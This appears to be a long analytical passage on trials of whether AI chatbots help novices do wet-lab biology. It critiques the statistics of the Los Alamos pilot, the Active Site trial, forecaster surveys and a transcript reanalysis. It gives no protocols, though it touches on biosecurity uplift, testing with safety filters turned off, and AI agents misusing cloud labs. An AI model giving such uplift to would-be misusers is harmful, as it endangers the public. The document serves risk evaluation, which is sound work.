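The episode suggests that a typed test was a sensible choice for that system. If people given voice, video and text mostly fall back on text, a typed test probably captures most of the help they would get. But that would stop being true once a live system became easier to use than a chat window. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that vision, video and voice will likely be essential to the kind of AI laboratory assistant most useful to people with little skill.

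Some of the volunteers' complaints are also easy to fix. Camera glasses remove the need to find a place for the camera, and users can often choose a different voice. Getting the timing of speech right is harder, as Zhao and colleagues found with much newer systems.

### The results

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished all three days, compared with one of the five controls. After two attempts, those numbers rose to four and three, according to the paper.

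Three of five controls succeeded within two attempts, if success means completing all three days. The paper's person-by-person results show that two more controls did so on the second attempt. The text reports only one more success, which would make the total two of five, possibly because the instrument found no protein in the sample from one of those two controls.

A similar thing happened in the AI group, where one of the people who finished at the first attempt had no detectable protein. This matters because the paper defines success in the final test as detecting the protein. The results therefore depend a good deal on what counts as finishing:

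| Measure | With o1 | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished at the first attempt, protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished within two attempts, protein confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The AI group is ahead in every row, but in three of the four rows by only one person. Even the largest gap could easily be luck. Four of the ten people finished at the first attempt. Suppose that the AI made no difference, and that these four would have finished in either group. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten. In 50 of them exactly three of the four are in the AI group, and in another 5 all four are. The probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI is therefore:

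(50 + 5) ÷ 210 ≈ 0.26

If the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this good about one time in four. For the results after two attempts, it would do so one time in two. With groups this small, and one control finishing at the first attempt, all five people with o1 would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Nearly all the difference between the groups at the first attempt arose on the second day. Nine of the ten people passed the first day. Three of the five with o1 then passed the second, as did one of the four remaining controls, and all four of them passed the third. The pilot therefore mostly compares how nine people did on one day's work, and the paper doesn't trace the AI group's successes that day to any particular advice. The people in that group may have received better instructions or been better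 with their hands.

### What limits the comparison

When participants got stuck, an expert helped them, for example by helping to write another prompt while trying not to give away the next step. The expert also gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This help let the researchers observe more people in the later stages, but it meant the pilot didn't measure what a person could do alone in either group. In the AI group, help with prompts is a form of elicitation that someone working in secret wouldn't have. In the control group, the same expert substituted for the mentor whose absence is supposed to be the main barrier.

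The second attempts also differed. Two of the four controls who tried again appear to have kept their first-day success and restarted on the second day, while everyone else went back to the beginning. One of those two then finished.

The task also left little room for the AI to improve results. If three of five controls finish within two attempts, the highest possible risk ratio is 1.67, even if everyone with AI succeeds. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI. They add that help the controls received may partly explain their success.

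Participants said that o1's typed answers were often too detailed, and that sifting through them slowed the work down. A live coach could in principle avoid this by giving one instruction, waiting, and then giving the next. The volunteers in the design stage had a coach that could do that, but they still preferred to read. For beginners at the bench in 2024 or 2025, live coaches seem to have interrupted too much.

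The participants had no laboratory experience, but they were employees of a national laboratory and may well have been more comfortable with technical instructions than most beginners. They also had a working laboratory and every material they needed, so the trial did not test whether someone could set one up.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance at all. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, so researchers should instead keep detailed records of what participants do and where the AI helps or misleads them. Their own study shows the value of close observation, because a count of successes would not have revealed the red-button problem. But differences between people are a reason to run larger trials, since random assignment evens them out as the groups grow. A developer deciding whether a model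 is too risky to release without safeguards also needs some idea of how large the uplift is, which a detailed description of ten people can't provide.

They also see a possible safeguard in the model's weakness with equipment. Developers could train models to refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. This would withhold the help that beginners need most in the lab, but it would also affect students who don't have the manual. Beginners could still find many of the same instructions online.

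### Other small bench pilots

Very few other groups have published comparable studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Active Site's paper on its own much larger trial, describes earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. The three it cites are the Los Alamos pilot, one by Anthropic, and a source listed as "D'Cruz 2025".

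That last source, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), summarises two years of the British institute's testing and covers its internal bench studies in two sentences. It reports that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

This is weaker evidence of uplift than it may sound. The report doesn't give the number of participants or any results for people without AI, and the Los Alamos controls showed that some beginners can manage a laboratory task with only the internet. The link between use and success could mean that the model helped, or that the most determined participants both asked more questions and worked harder at the bench. The report also doesn't say whether participants typed or had live help. The institute says it aims to publish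 more of this research.

The AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group using only the internet. The institute also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its grading. These tests are evidence that the instructions can work, but not that the non-experts could have carried them out.

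The report also describes AI models as increasingly able to provide "real-time lab support", but the detailed results behind that phrase come from written questions and still pictures rather than live coaching. In the picture tests, the model receives an image and a question a novice might ask, for example about a reading on a piece of test equipment. Models first outperformed experts on these tests in mid-2025. A model that can read an instrument from a photo is presumably less likely to mention a red button that isn't there. However, as with the Virology Capabilities Test, someone has already chosen the picture and asked a relevant question.

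Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an older, smaller pilot from 2024, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. It doesn't say whether participants typed or spoke to Claude, though typing is much more likely given the date.

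Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. The result supports, only for easy procedures, the view of Jia and colleagues that basic bench skill is not a real barrier. When nearly everyone succeeds, a trial can't detect uplift from any kind of help, typed or live.

Anthropic sensibly concluded that it needed a larger study of harder work, and co-sponsored one through the Frontier Model Forum, alongside the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio. That study appears to be Active Site's trial, which the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded.

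## The Active Site trial: 153 novices, eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial had about fifteen times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot and gave them eight weeks instead of three days. Novices with chatbots were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with only the internet, but so few people in either group finished that this result is weaker than it sounds. It is even weaker as evidence about live coaching, because the participants almost certainly typed their questions.

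### The design

The researchers recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. According to the trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, about four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and a third from other sciences and engineering. Those who took a non-verbal reasoning test averaged about 115, against a norm of 100, so the group was not a cross-section of the public.

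Everyone first had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus AI and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including those released during the trial, and the researchers had the models' safety filters turned off. The internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Both groups could read forums but couldn't post, email or message, which kept them from asking a person for help.

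Participants worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The first task was a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were growing cells (cell culture), assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was a laboratory measurement. The instructions stated only the goal of each task, and staff taught only safety, so participants had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not study the subject at home.

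This avoided a problem with the Los Alamos pilot, where an expert stepped in when people got stuck. It also made the work harder than it would be for a determined person who could read in the evenings and ask strangers for advice. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which such a person might lack.

The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups before anyone assessed them. The researchers registered their main measure publicly before the trial began, and registered the full analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They did make changes, such as lowering the threshold for success in virus production after the trial because they had supplied too little material for the original target to be fair. They still did not know who was in which group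 when they made that change, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, has members that might welcome a finding of low uplift. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design. Blinding and preregistration also left little room for a funder to influence the main result.

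The trial cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, considers this less expensive than it may seem, in an article on the trial's lessons for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He puts the cost of two written tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Developers can reuse a written test, but every new trial needs new participants.

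### Nine successes

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 controls (6.6%):

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The 95% interval for this risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, that range is consistent with the chatbot cutting success to below 2% or raising it to about 17%. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

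The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, or about 44 people in all, but only nine did.

Five of the controls succeeded and 71 failed, so their odds of success were 5 to 71. If AI doubled those odds to 10 to 71, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. The researchers calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect (its statistical power). Even if AI had tripled the odds, that chance would have been only 73%.

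The result is more precise in percentage points. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, which rules out the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. AI could still have doubled the success rate, because when success is rare, doubling it adds only a few successful people per hundred. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to know how many more people could do the work, but much less informative about whether chatbots make an individual novice twice as likely to succeed.

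None of the nine had made a virus from start to finish. The researchers kept the tasks separate and supplied what each one needed, so nobody had to use their own product from one task in the next. Still, in *Bio hazards* (2026), Righetti warns against dismissing the fact that any novices succeeded. Most of those who did had no AI, so the warning is about how hard the work is rather than about uplift.

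### Cell culture and the other tasks

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, which makes some of those comparisons more informative.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
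| Laboratory measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that did meet the cutoff. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

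The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped and makes significance easier to reach. They also did not correct for testing four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any task and the results were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck. Comparing only regular attenders could also unbalance the randomly assigned groups, though similar numbers dropped out of each. The result is still a reasonable sign of a modest benefit, and a second trial could confirm it.

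The researchers regard cell culture as rich in tacit knowledge. It requires careful hand technique to avoid contamination and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the controls still taught themselves to do it within eight weeks, which fits the view of Jia and colleagues that lack of bench experience is a weak barrier. The trial's researchers describe success without AI as "much higher at baseline than anticipated", but the pilot simulations used to set the trial's size were based on an assumed rate of 53%, almost exactly the rate observed.

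Typed help did best on cell culture, a hands-on task. This counts against the argument about live coaching, because if chatbots conveyed hands-on skill as poorly as that argument assumes, they should have helped least there. The liquid-handling results point the same way. Successful people in the AI group typically needed five attempts and successful controls eight, although the paper does not treat this difference as significant. A chatbot can help with such work without teaching hand movements, for example by doing the calculations or giving clear instructions at the start. So typed help appears to have been useful in hands-on tasks, but the trial does not show which part of the work it improved.

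DNA assembly was the big disappointment. The pilot simulations had assumed that AI would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5%. In the trial, fewer than one in five people succeeded in either group, and the AI group did slightly worse. The models frequently got the analysis wrong and recommended the wrong materials, even though much of this task is done on a computer and would seem to suit a chatbot. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, says in *Bio hazards* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later examined the conversations and concluded that both bad advice and a lack of hands-on skill held people back. A camera pointed at someone's hands would have done little to prevent the bad advice.

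### Estimates made after the fact

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effect differs from task to task but is probably similar, so results from tasks with many successes help make the estimates for tasks with few more precise. The model also accounts for differences in participants' ability.

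For the three core tasks combined, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. A simple count of successes among the same people gave 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. For a typical new task of the same kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little.

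These are the best available estimates of the size of the effect, but they do not establish that there is one, because both ranges include 1 and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how the trial had gone. Four versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled results, so the figure is less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice. The figure still assumes that AI's effects on such different tasks have something in common, and the poor result for DNA assembly gives some reason to doubt that.

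The paper also argues from the top of the range that effects above about 2.6-fold are unlikely. That is fair for novices using chatbots from mid-2025, but it can't rule out larger effects from live coaching, since none of the data is known to come from it.

The most favourable results for AI were on partial progress. The researchers split the four tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI group did better at 21 of them. (Active Site's shorter summary of the trial gives 16 of 17.) In a second model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

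The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so if a few more people in the AI group start a task, the group can stay ahead all the way through. Some of the early steps also required little skill, such as reporting a start or requesting materials, whether or not the materials were right. In the DNA task, the AI group made its first requests sooner than the controls but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate.

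The researchers had also set a halfway mark for each task before the trial, which gives a cleaner test of partial progress. More of the AI group reached it in cell culture, DNA assembly and the measurement task, while the groups were almost identical in virus production. None of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence on partial progress supports the claim that chatbots help novices get started and probably help them get somewhat further. It is plausible, but only a guess, that those people would have finished with a few more months.

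### Phones, photos and YouTube

The trial gave participants smartphones as well as laptops, so the AI group had the basic equipment to show a model their work. The group was allowed to use OpenAI's GPT-4 series, which includes GPT-4o, the model built for spoken conversation, so some participants may have been able to talk to a chatbot at the bench. But the paper does not mention voice or live video anywhere. It measures use in prompts, amounts of text and uploaded images. According to the paper, participants reached their tools through a web page in the browser, which suggests ordinary chat. If anyone used a live mode, the published results do not separate them from the other participants.

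Photo uploads were the closest thing to camera-based coaching that the researchers measured. Only about 60% of the AI group were recorded uploading at least one image, even though the training had covered the models' ability to read images. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all AI use.

People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Each increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) in the number of images was associated with odds of success 0.95 times as high, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. Photos may not have helped, or they may have helped but been sent more often by people whose cells were dying. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants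 decided how many images to send. The interval is also wide enough to include a useful benefit.

The total amount of AI use, which ranged from almost nothing to a very large volume of text, did not predict success either. In the UK AI Security Institute's bench studies, by contrast, heavier users were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern shows what would happen if everyone used the models more. Righetti cites the missing photos as a possible reason a trial might understate what a model can do, but concedes that more data are needed to know whether photos help. Novices may also take a long time to learn to use a model well, and other companies may need months to build useful tools on top of it.

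Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, even though the AI group used chatbots more than any one website. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that chatbots were helping them fell, while the controls became more confident that chatbots would have helped them.

The researchers see the YouTube ratings as a sign that demonstration may teach technique better than text. They add that novices may need new interfaces, such as augmented reality, which overlays guidance on what the wearer sees. The participants were comparing recorded video with chat, so their ratings don't show whether live coaching would help.

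Recorded video shows a learner an expert's hands, whereas a live coach usually sees the learner's hands and replies in words. If novices liked YouTube because they could watch someone do the work properly, spoken coaching alone would not give them that. They might still benefit from a coach that could see their mistakes, but nobody in the trial is known to have tried one. The ratings support interfaces that show people what to do, which live coaching does only if it includes pictures or overlays.

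The ratings also have problems. The AI group had chatbots from three companies, so people who found AI helpful may have split their votes among them, while YouTube had no close rival. Finding something helpful is also different from succeeding because of it. Each standard deviation increase in YouTube searches was associated with 1.45 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the interval of 0.96 to 2.18 just includes no effect. The association could also reflect keener people watching more videos.

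### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their predictions.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
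|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people forget how hard a skill was to learn. The biosecurity experts fell between them and the superforecasters. Yet the virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. So the virologists misjudged the novices more than they misjudged the AI. With groups this small, these differences could be due to chance.

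The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own count 26 did, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The median fell to 0.2%.

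That is a small response to a result that surprised most of them. Part of the reason may be that the question covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, and novices with chatbots have little to do with accidents in professional laboratories. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would also need much more than the skills tested in the trial.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without. This result raised the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%. An earlier survey from the same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gave a similar estimate of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make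 a known dangerous virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic genetic material.

These numbers show how experts reason and don't measure risk. An expert who hears that novices have become five times as successful with AI will also assume that the models have improved in other ways, and may raise their risk estimate partly for that reason.

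*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a paper on the earlier survey, suggests that written test results can strongly affect experts' risk estimates. The median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The latest models do about as well as such teams, according to *Bio hazards*. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, experts who raise their estimates that much on an assumption that includes a test score should want to know whether performance on the test carries over to the bench, and in mid-2025 most of it apparently did not.

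The forecasters' median predictions for a real repeat of the trial were success rates with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have tended to exceed such forecasts. The forecasters were also asked to assume the same design with newer models, so they weren't predicting the effect of a live coach. Active Site had a follow-up trial scheduled for 2026, and Righetti wants such trials to become routine.

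### Novices or trained people?

Some researchers think the trial studied the wrong people. In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange argues that the field has focused on novices when the real danger comes from "mid-tier actors", who are more skilled than beginners. One reason for this focus, according to the interview, is that undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is also particularly worried about people with some expertise, according to *Bio hazards*.

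Their concern makes sense. People with training are likely to benefit from a better model before novices do, because they can ask a precise question, notice when an answer looks wrong, and carry out the parts that are right. If governments wait for a trial to show that novices can succeed, the more dangerous change may already have happened. There is some historical support for this concern, since Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training.

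One reason to study novices is that far more people lack laboratory training than have it. Another is that some trained people could do harm without AI, so a chatbot adds less to the danger they pose. If the easiest routes to misuse need only basic bench skills, as Jia and colleagues believe, a modest improvement among beginners could matter a great deal. Righetti adds that the trial at least settled how well novices do without AI, which experts had disputed.

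Both novices and trained people seem worth studying, but trials with trained people have mostly stopped at written plans. *Bio hazards* reports that the field lacks good data on whether AI helps experts more than novices. Active Site's trial cannot fill that gap because everyone in it had very little biology experience. Within that limited range, prior experience made no difference to success at cell culture. Non-verbal reasoning mattered much more, and participants with higher scores had clearly better odds of success.

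Righetti agrees that researchers need to study experts and says such trials will be substantially harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight because someone could misuse it. Torres would like to know how much "AI power users", people skilled at getting the most out of models, would gain.

The choice of participants also affects how much a typed trial could miss. A camera would probably add least for biologists with bench experience, like those in Anthropic's protocol trials. Someone who understands the theory but has never done bench work might gain a lot from having the AI watch them work, while an experienced technician with a gap in theory could get most of the help they need by typing.

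## Why the chatbots did not help: a second look at the transcripts

In the Active Site trial, novices with chatbots did slightly worse at assembling DNA than novices with only the internet. Some people took the results as confirmation that tacit knowledge holds beginners back. Others said the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough to help. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the trial's records to find out who was right. They reconstructed timelines of what participants did and analysed their conversations with the chatbots.

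Whether live coaching would have worked better depends on why the chatbots did not help. If novices had good instructions but failed to carry them out, a coach watching their hands might have helped some of them succeed. Hearing the instructions spoken aloud would have made no difference if they were wrong.

### One choice, made at a computer

Finding bad advice in the transcripts is slow work. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the group sent tens of thousands over eight weeks. Righetti had already asked in his METR article how researchers could search hundreds of pages for places where the models gave wrong advice.

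Rodriguez and colleagues kept the problem manageable by focusing on one decision with a known right answer. Before starting the laboratory part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right inputs from a supplied list and a suitable method for joining them. They could make these choices entirely at a computer, and nobody could succeed at the task without making them correctly. The researchers also expected a chatbot to give correct advice if the user supplied enough context.

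In the trial's original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed. On those figures, nearly everyone who requested materials knew what to use, but most of them then failed in the lab.

However, the original coding gave credit to anyone whose request included the right inputs, even though many people had also asked for several others. A volunteer in the watch trial could similarly take eight springs from a drawer because one must fit. They would have the right spring but might not know which one it was.

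The participants' laboratory notebooks recorded what they had used. Rodriguez and colleagues re-coded each person by their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. They found that 27 people had used the wrong inputs, including the four the trial had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right inputs but used the wrong method.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
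|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right inputs | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench on their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be nearly twice as high as it first appeared:

12/29 ≈ 41%, compared with 12/56 ≈ 21%

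Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had made a wrong choice, 17 had chosen correctly, and 17 had never requested materials. The last group is hard to classify because some of them may simply have left. Thirteen people in the AI group attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions.

### Why 41% is probably too high

The 41% figure describes people who chose correctly, and they may have been better at the whole task. Someone who works carefully through a list of inputs may also measure carefully and keep better notes. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the other 31 would have failed at the bench even with the right inputs and method.

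Coding people by their last attempt may also push the figure up. Someone who chose correctly but failed because of poor technique might have blamed the choice and switched to something else. The re-coding would count that person as having chosen wrongly, whereas everyone who succeeded is certain to be among the 29. It could also push the figure down, since someone who found the right combination in the final week may have had time for only one try.

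Nor is 41% the chance of success on a single attempt. Participants could try as often as they liked, and a person with a 16% chance on each of three independent tries has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.84³ ≈ 0.41

So even if the figure is right, the bench work may have been very difficult for these novices. The figure also comes from only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

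### Where the wrong choices came from

A notebook can show that someone used the wrong inputs, but not why. The model may have had everything it needed and still given a wrong answer. The participant may have left out the list of available inputs, or asked so vaguely that the model had to guess. Or the model may have been right, and the participant misunderstood or overruled it. The last explanation is plausible because novices in the desk-based study by Zhang and colleagues often scored lower than the models did alone.

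The transcripts help to separate these explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the original paper on the trial, had already attributed the models' limited usefulness to "difficulties eliciting accurate, task-specific outputs", which involves both the models and how people used them. Because that paper did not attribute the result to hand skill alone, the reanalysis contradicts it less than its framing suggests. The reanalysis mainly changes the estimate of how many people began the lab work with a workable plan.

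Comparing DNA assembly with cell culture, the task where chatbots seemed to help most, also points towards bad advice as the explanation. According to the trial's paper, participants successfully got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the advice on DNA assembly was often wrong. However, this compares only two tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either task in the full trial.

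The re-coding covers a single step, which Rodriguez and colleagues chose because it needs no hand skill. Every failure there was therefore bound to be a failure of advice or understanding, and the count can't show how often bad advice spoiled the trial's other tasks. SecureBio had also taken a side nine days earlier, when it published the essay by Jia and colleagues arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier. Nelly Mak is an author of both pieces. That is a reason to check the interpretation carefully, but the notebook counts don't depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge.

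The counts of 56, 33 and 29 also cover only the AI group. Controls had to make the same choice, and 18% of them completed the task without a chatbot. According to the trial's paper, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that finding probably reflects the same generous coding. The chatbots may have misled people if the notebooks showed that controls chose correctly much more often, but they merely failed to help if controls chose equally badly.

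The re-coding also weakens one of the more favourable results for AI, Active Site's finding that the AI group was ahead at every stage of the DNA task except the last. Some of that lead may disappear if the early stages gave people credit for requesting the right inputs along with several wrong ones. Recounting both groups' results from the notebooks would settle this.

### Newer models and badly written questions

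Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In the DNA task, for example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong inputs and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. They also found that the older models handled low-quality prompts much worse.

That second finding may matter more for beginners. In the watch trial, a poor prompt might be "which spring do I need?", with no mention of the type of watch or the springs in the drawer. An expert would know to include both.

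Giving a newer model the questions that novices actually asked is an easy way to study this. The wording stays the same, so a better answer must come from the model or from chance, and repeated runs can reduce the effect of chance. This method also tests the model on beginners' questions instead of an expert's.

Testing a newer model on the old transcripts cannot show what the novice would have done next. If the newer model's first reply is different, the rest of the old conversation no longer fits. The novice might have asked a better follow-up question, ignored the advice or become confused in some new way. Later messages also reflect the earlier model's mistakes, as when someone asks why a recommended method has failed. Catching such a mistake is useful, but the newer model might never have made it in a real conversation.

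If researchers select questions because an older model got them wrong, almost any other model will look better. A fair test would take a random sample of all the questions and have graders mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Rodriguez and colleagues are suitably cautious in concluding that future trials "could find greater uplift". Their results make it likely that a novice using a 2026 model would reach the bench with a workable plan more often. But better answers on a screen do not establish how often that novice's experiments would succeed, and measuring that would take a new trial.

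### What a live coach could have changed

A live coach would probably have been no better than a chatbot for most of the wrong choices in the DNA task. The information needed to choose was in computer files, which a camera pointed at the bench would not have shown. A model that gave the wrong answer in writing would presumably have given it in speech too. Live conversation also pushes a model to answer quickly, which doesn't suit a problem that needs careful analysis.

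Missing context is a better argument for live coaching. If a novice forgot to mention the list of inputs, an AI watching the laptop screen might have seen it, and one listening to the novice think aloud might have asked about it, though a typed chatbot could also ask. But if newer models can answer the same poorly written questions, then the questions contained enough information and the original model wasn't capable enough to use it.

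A bench camera might have caught a different kind of mistake. The notebooks show that some people requested the right inputs but then used the wrong ones. Even then, a coach could have warned them only if it could read the labels and had accurate information about which inputs to use.

Live coaching had the most to offer the 17 people who chose correctly and still failed. They may have had poor technique, missed a step or run out of time. Some may have followed bad written instructions for the bench work, so poor hand skill may not explain all 17 failures. A good coach could have helped with several of these problems.

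A rough calculation shows how much each kind of improvement could have helped. It assumes that perfect advice would have given all 60 people who requested materials the right inputs and method, and that 41% of them would then have succeeded. It also assumes that a perfect bench coach would have prevented every later failure.

| Improvement | Reach the bench with the right plan | Succeed |
|---|---|---|
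| None (actual result) | 29 | 12 |
| Perfect advice on the choice | 60 | About 25 |
| Perfect coaching at the bench | 29 | 29 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

With perfect advice alone, about 32% of the AI group would have succeeded, compared with 18% of the controls, a risk ratio of nearly 1.8. That estimate is generous because it assumes that the 31 people who had chosen wrongly would do as well at the bench as the others. If they were only half as likely to succeed, the total would be about 18 successes instead of 25, and the risk ratio would fall to roughly 1.3. Both ratios are higher than the trial's actual 0.85 on this task, and giving the advice would not require a camera or a microphone.

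Perfect coaching at the bench would have produced a few more successes than perfect advice, so it is hard to argue that hand skill was unimportant. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, real AI systems often failed to detect mistakes or warn about them in time. Better advice on the choice is much closer to what 2026 models can provide than perfect coaching is.

In this task, wrong or poorly elicited advice was probably the largest identifiable cause of failure, though trouble at the bench was also important. There is little evidence that typing itself held the chatbots back. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes a similar conclusion from the reanalysis, that mid-2025 models gave less help than a 2026 "frontier text-based source" could have. A typed trial with current models might therefore find considerably more uplift than Active Site did.

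Better typed advice would also increase the number of people whom live coaching could help. With the advice they had, 17 novices reached the bench with the right plan and failed. If all 60 had reached it with the right plan and 41% had succeeded, 35 would have failed there. So as models get better at planning, more beginners will reach the hands-on work, and tests of typed advice could miss more of the help that a good live coach would provide.

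The cause of failure also affects which precautions make sense. In a passage Turner quotes, Rodriguez and colleagues say that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract laboratories or remotely operated "cloud labs". Insiders already have the skills, and an outside laboratory can supply them. If bad advice was the main barrier, better models would lower it, and safeguards on the models would matter more.

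## Smart glasses that watch bench work: LabOS and tests on laboratory video

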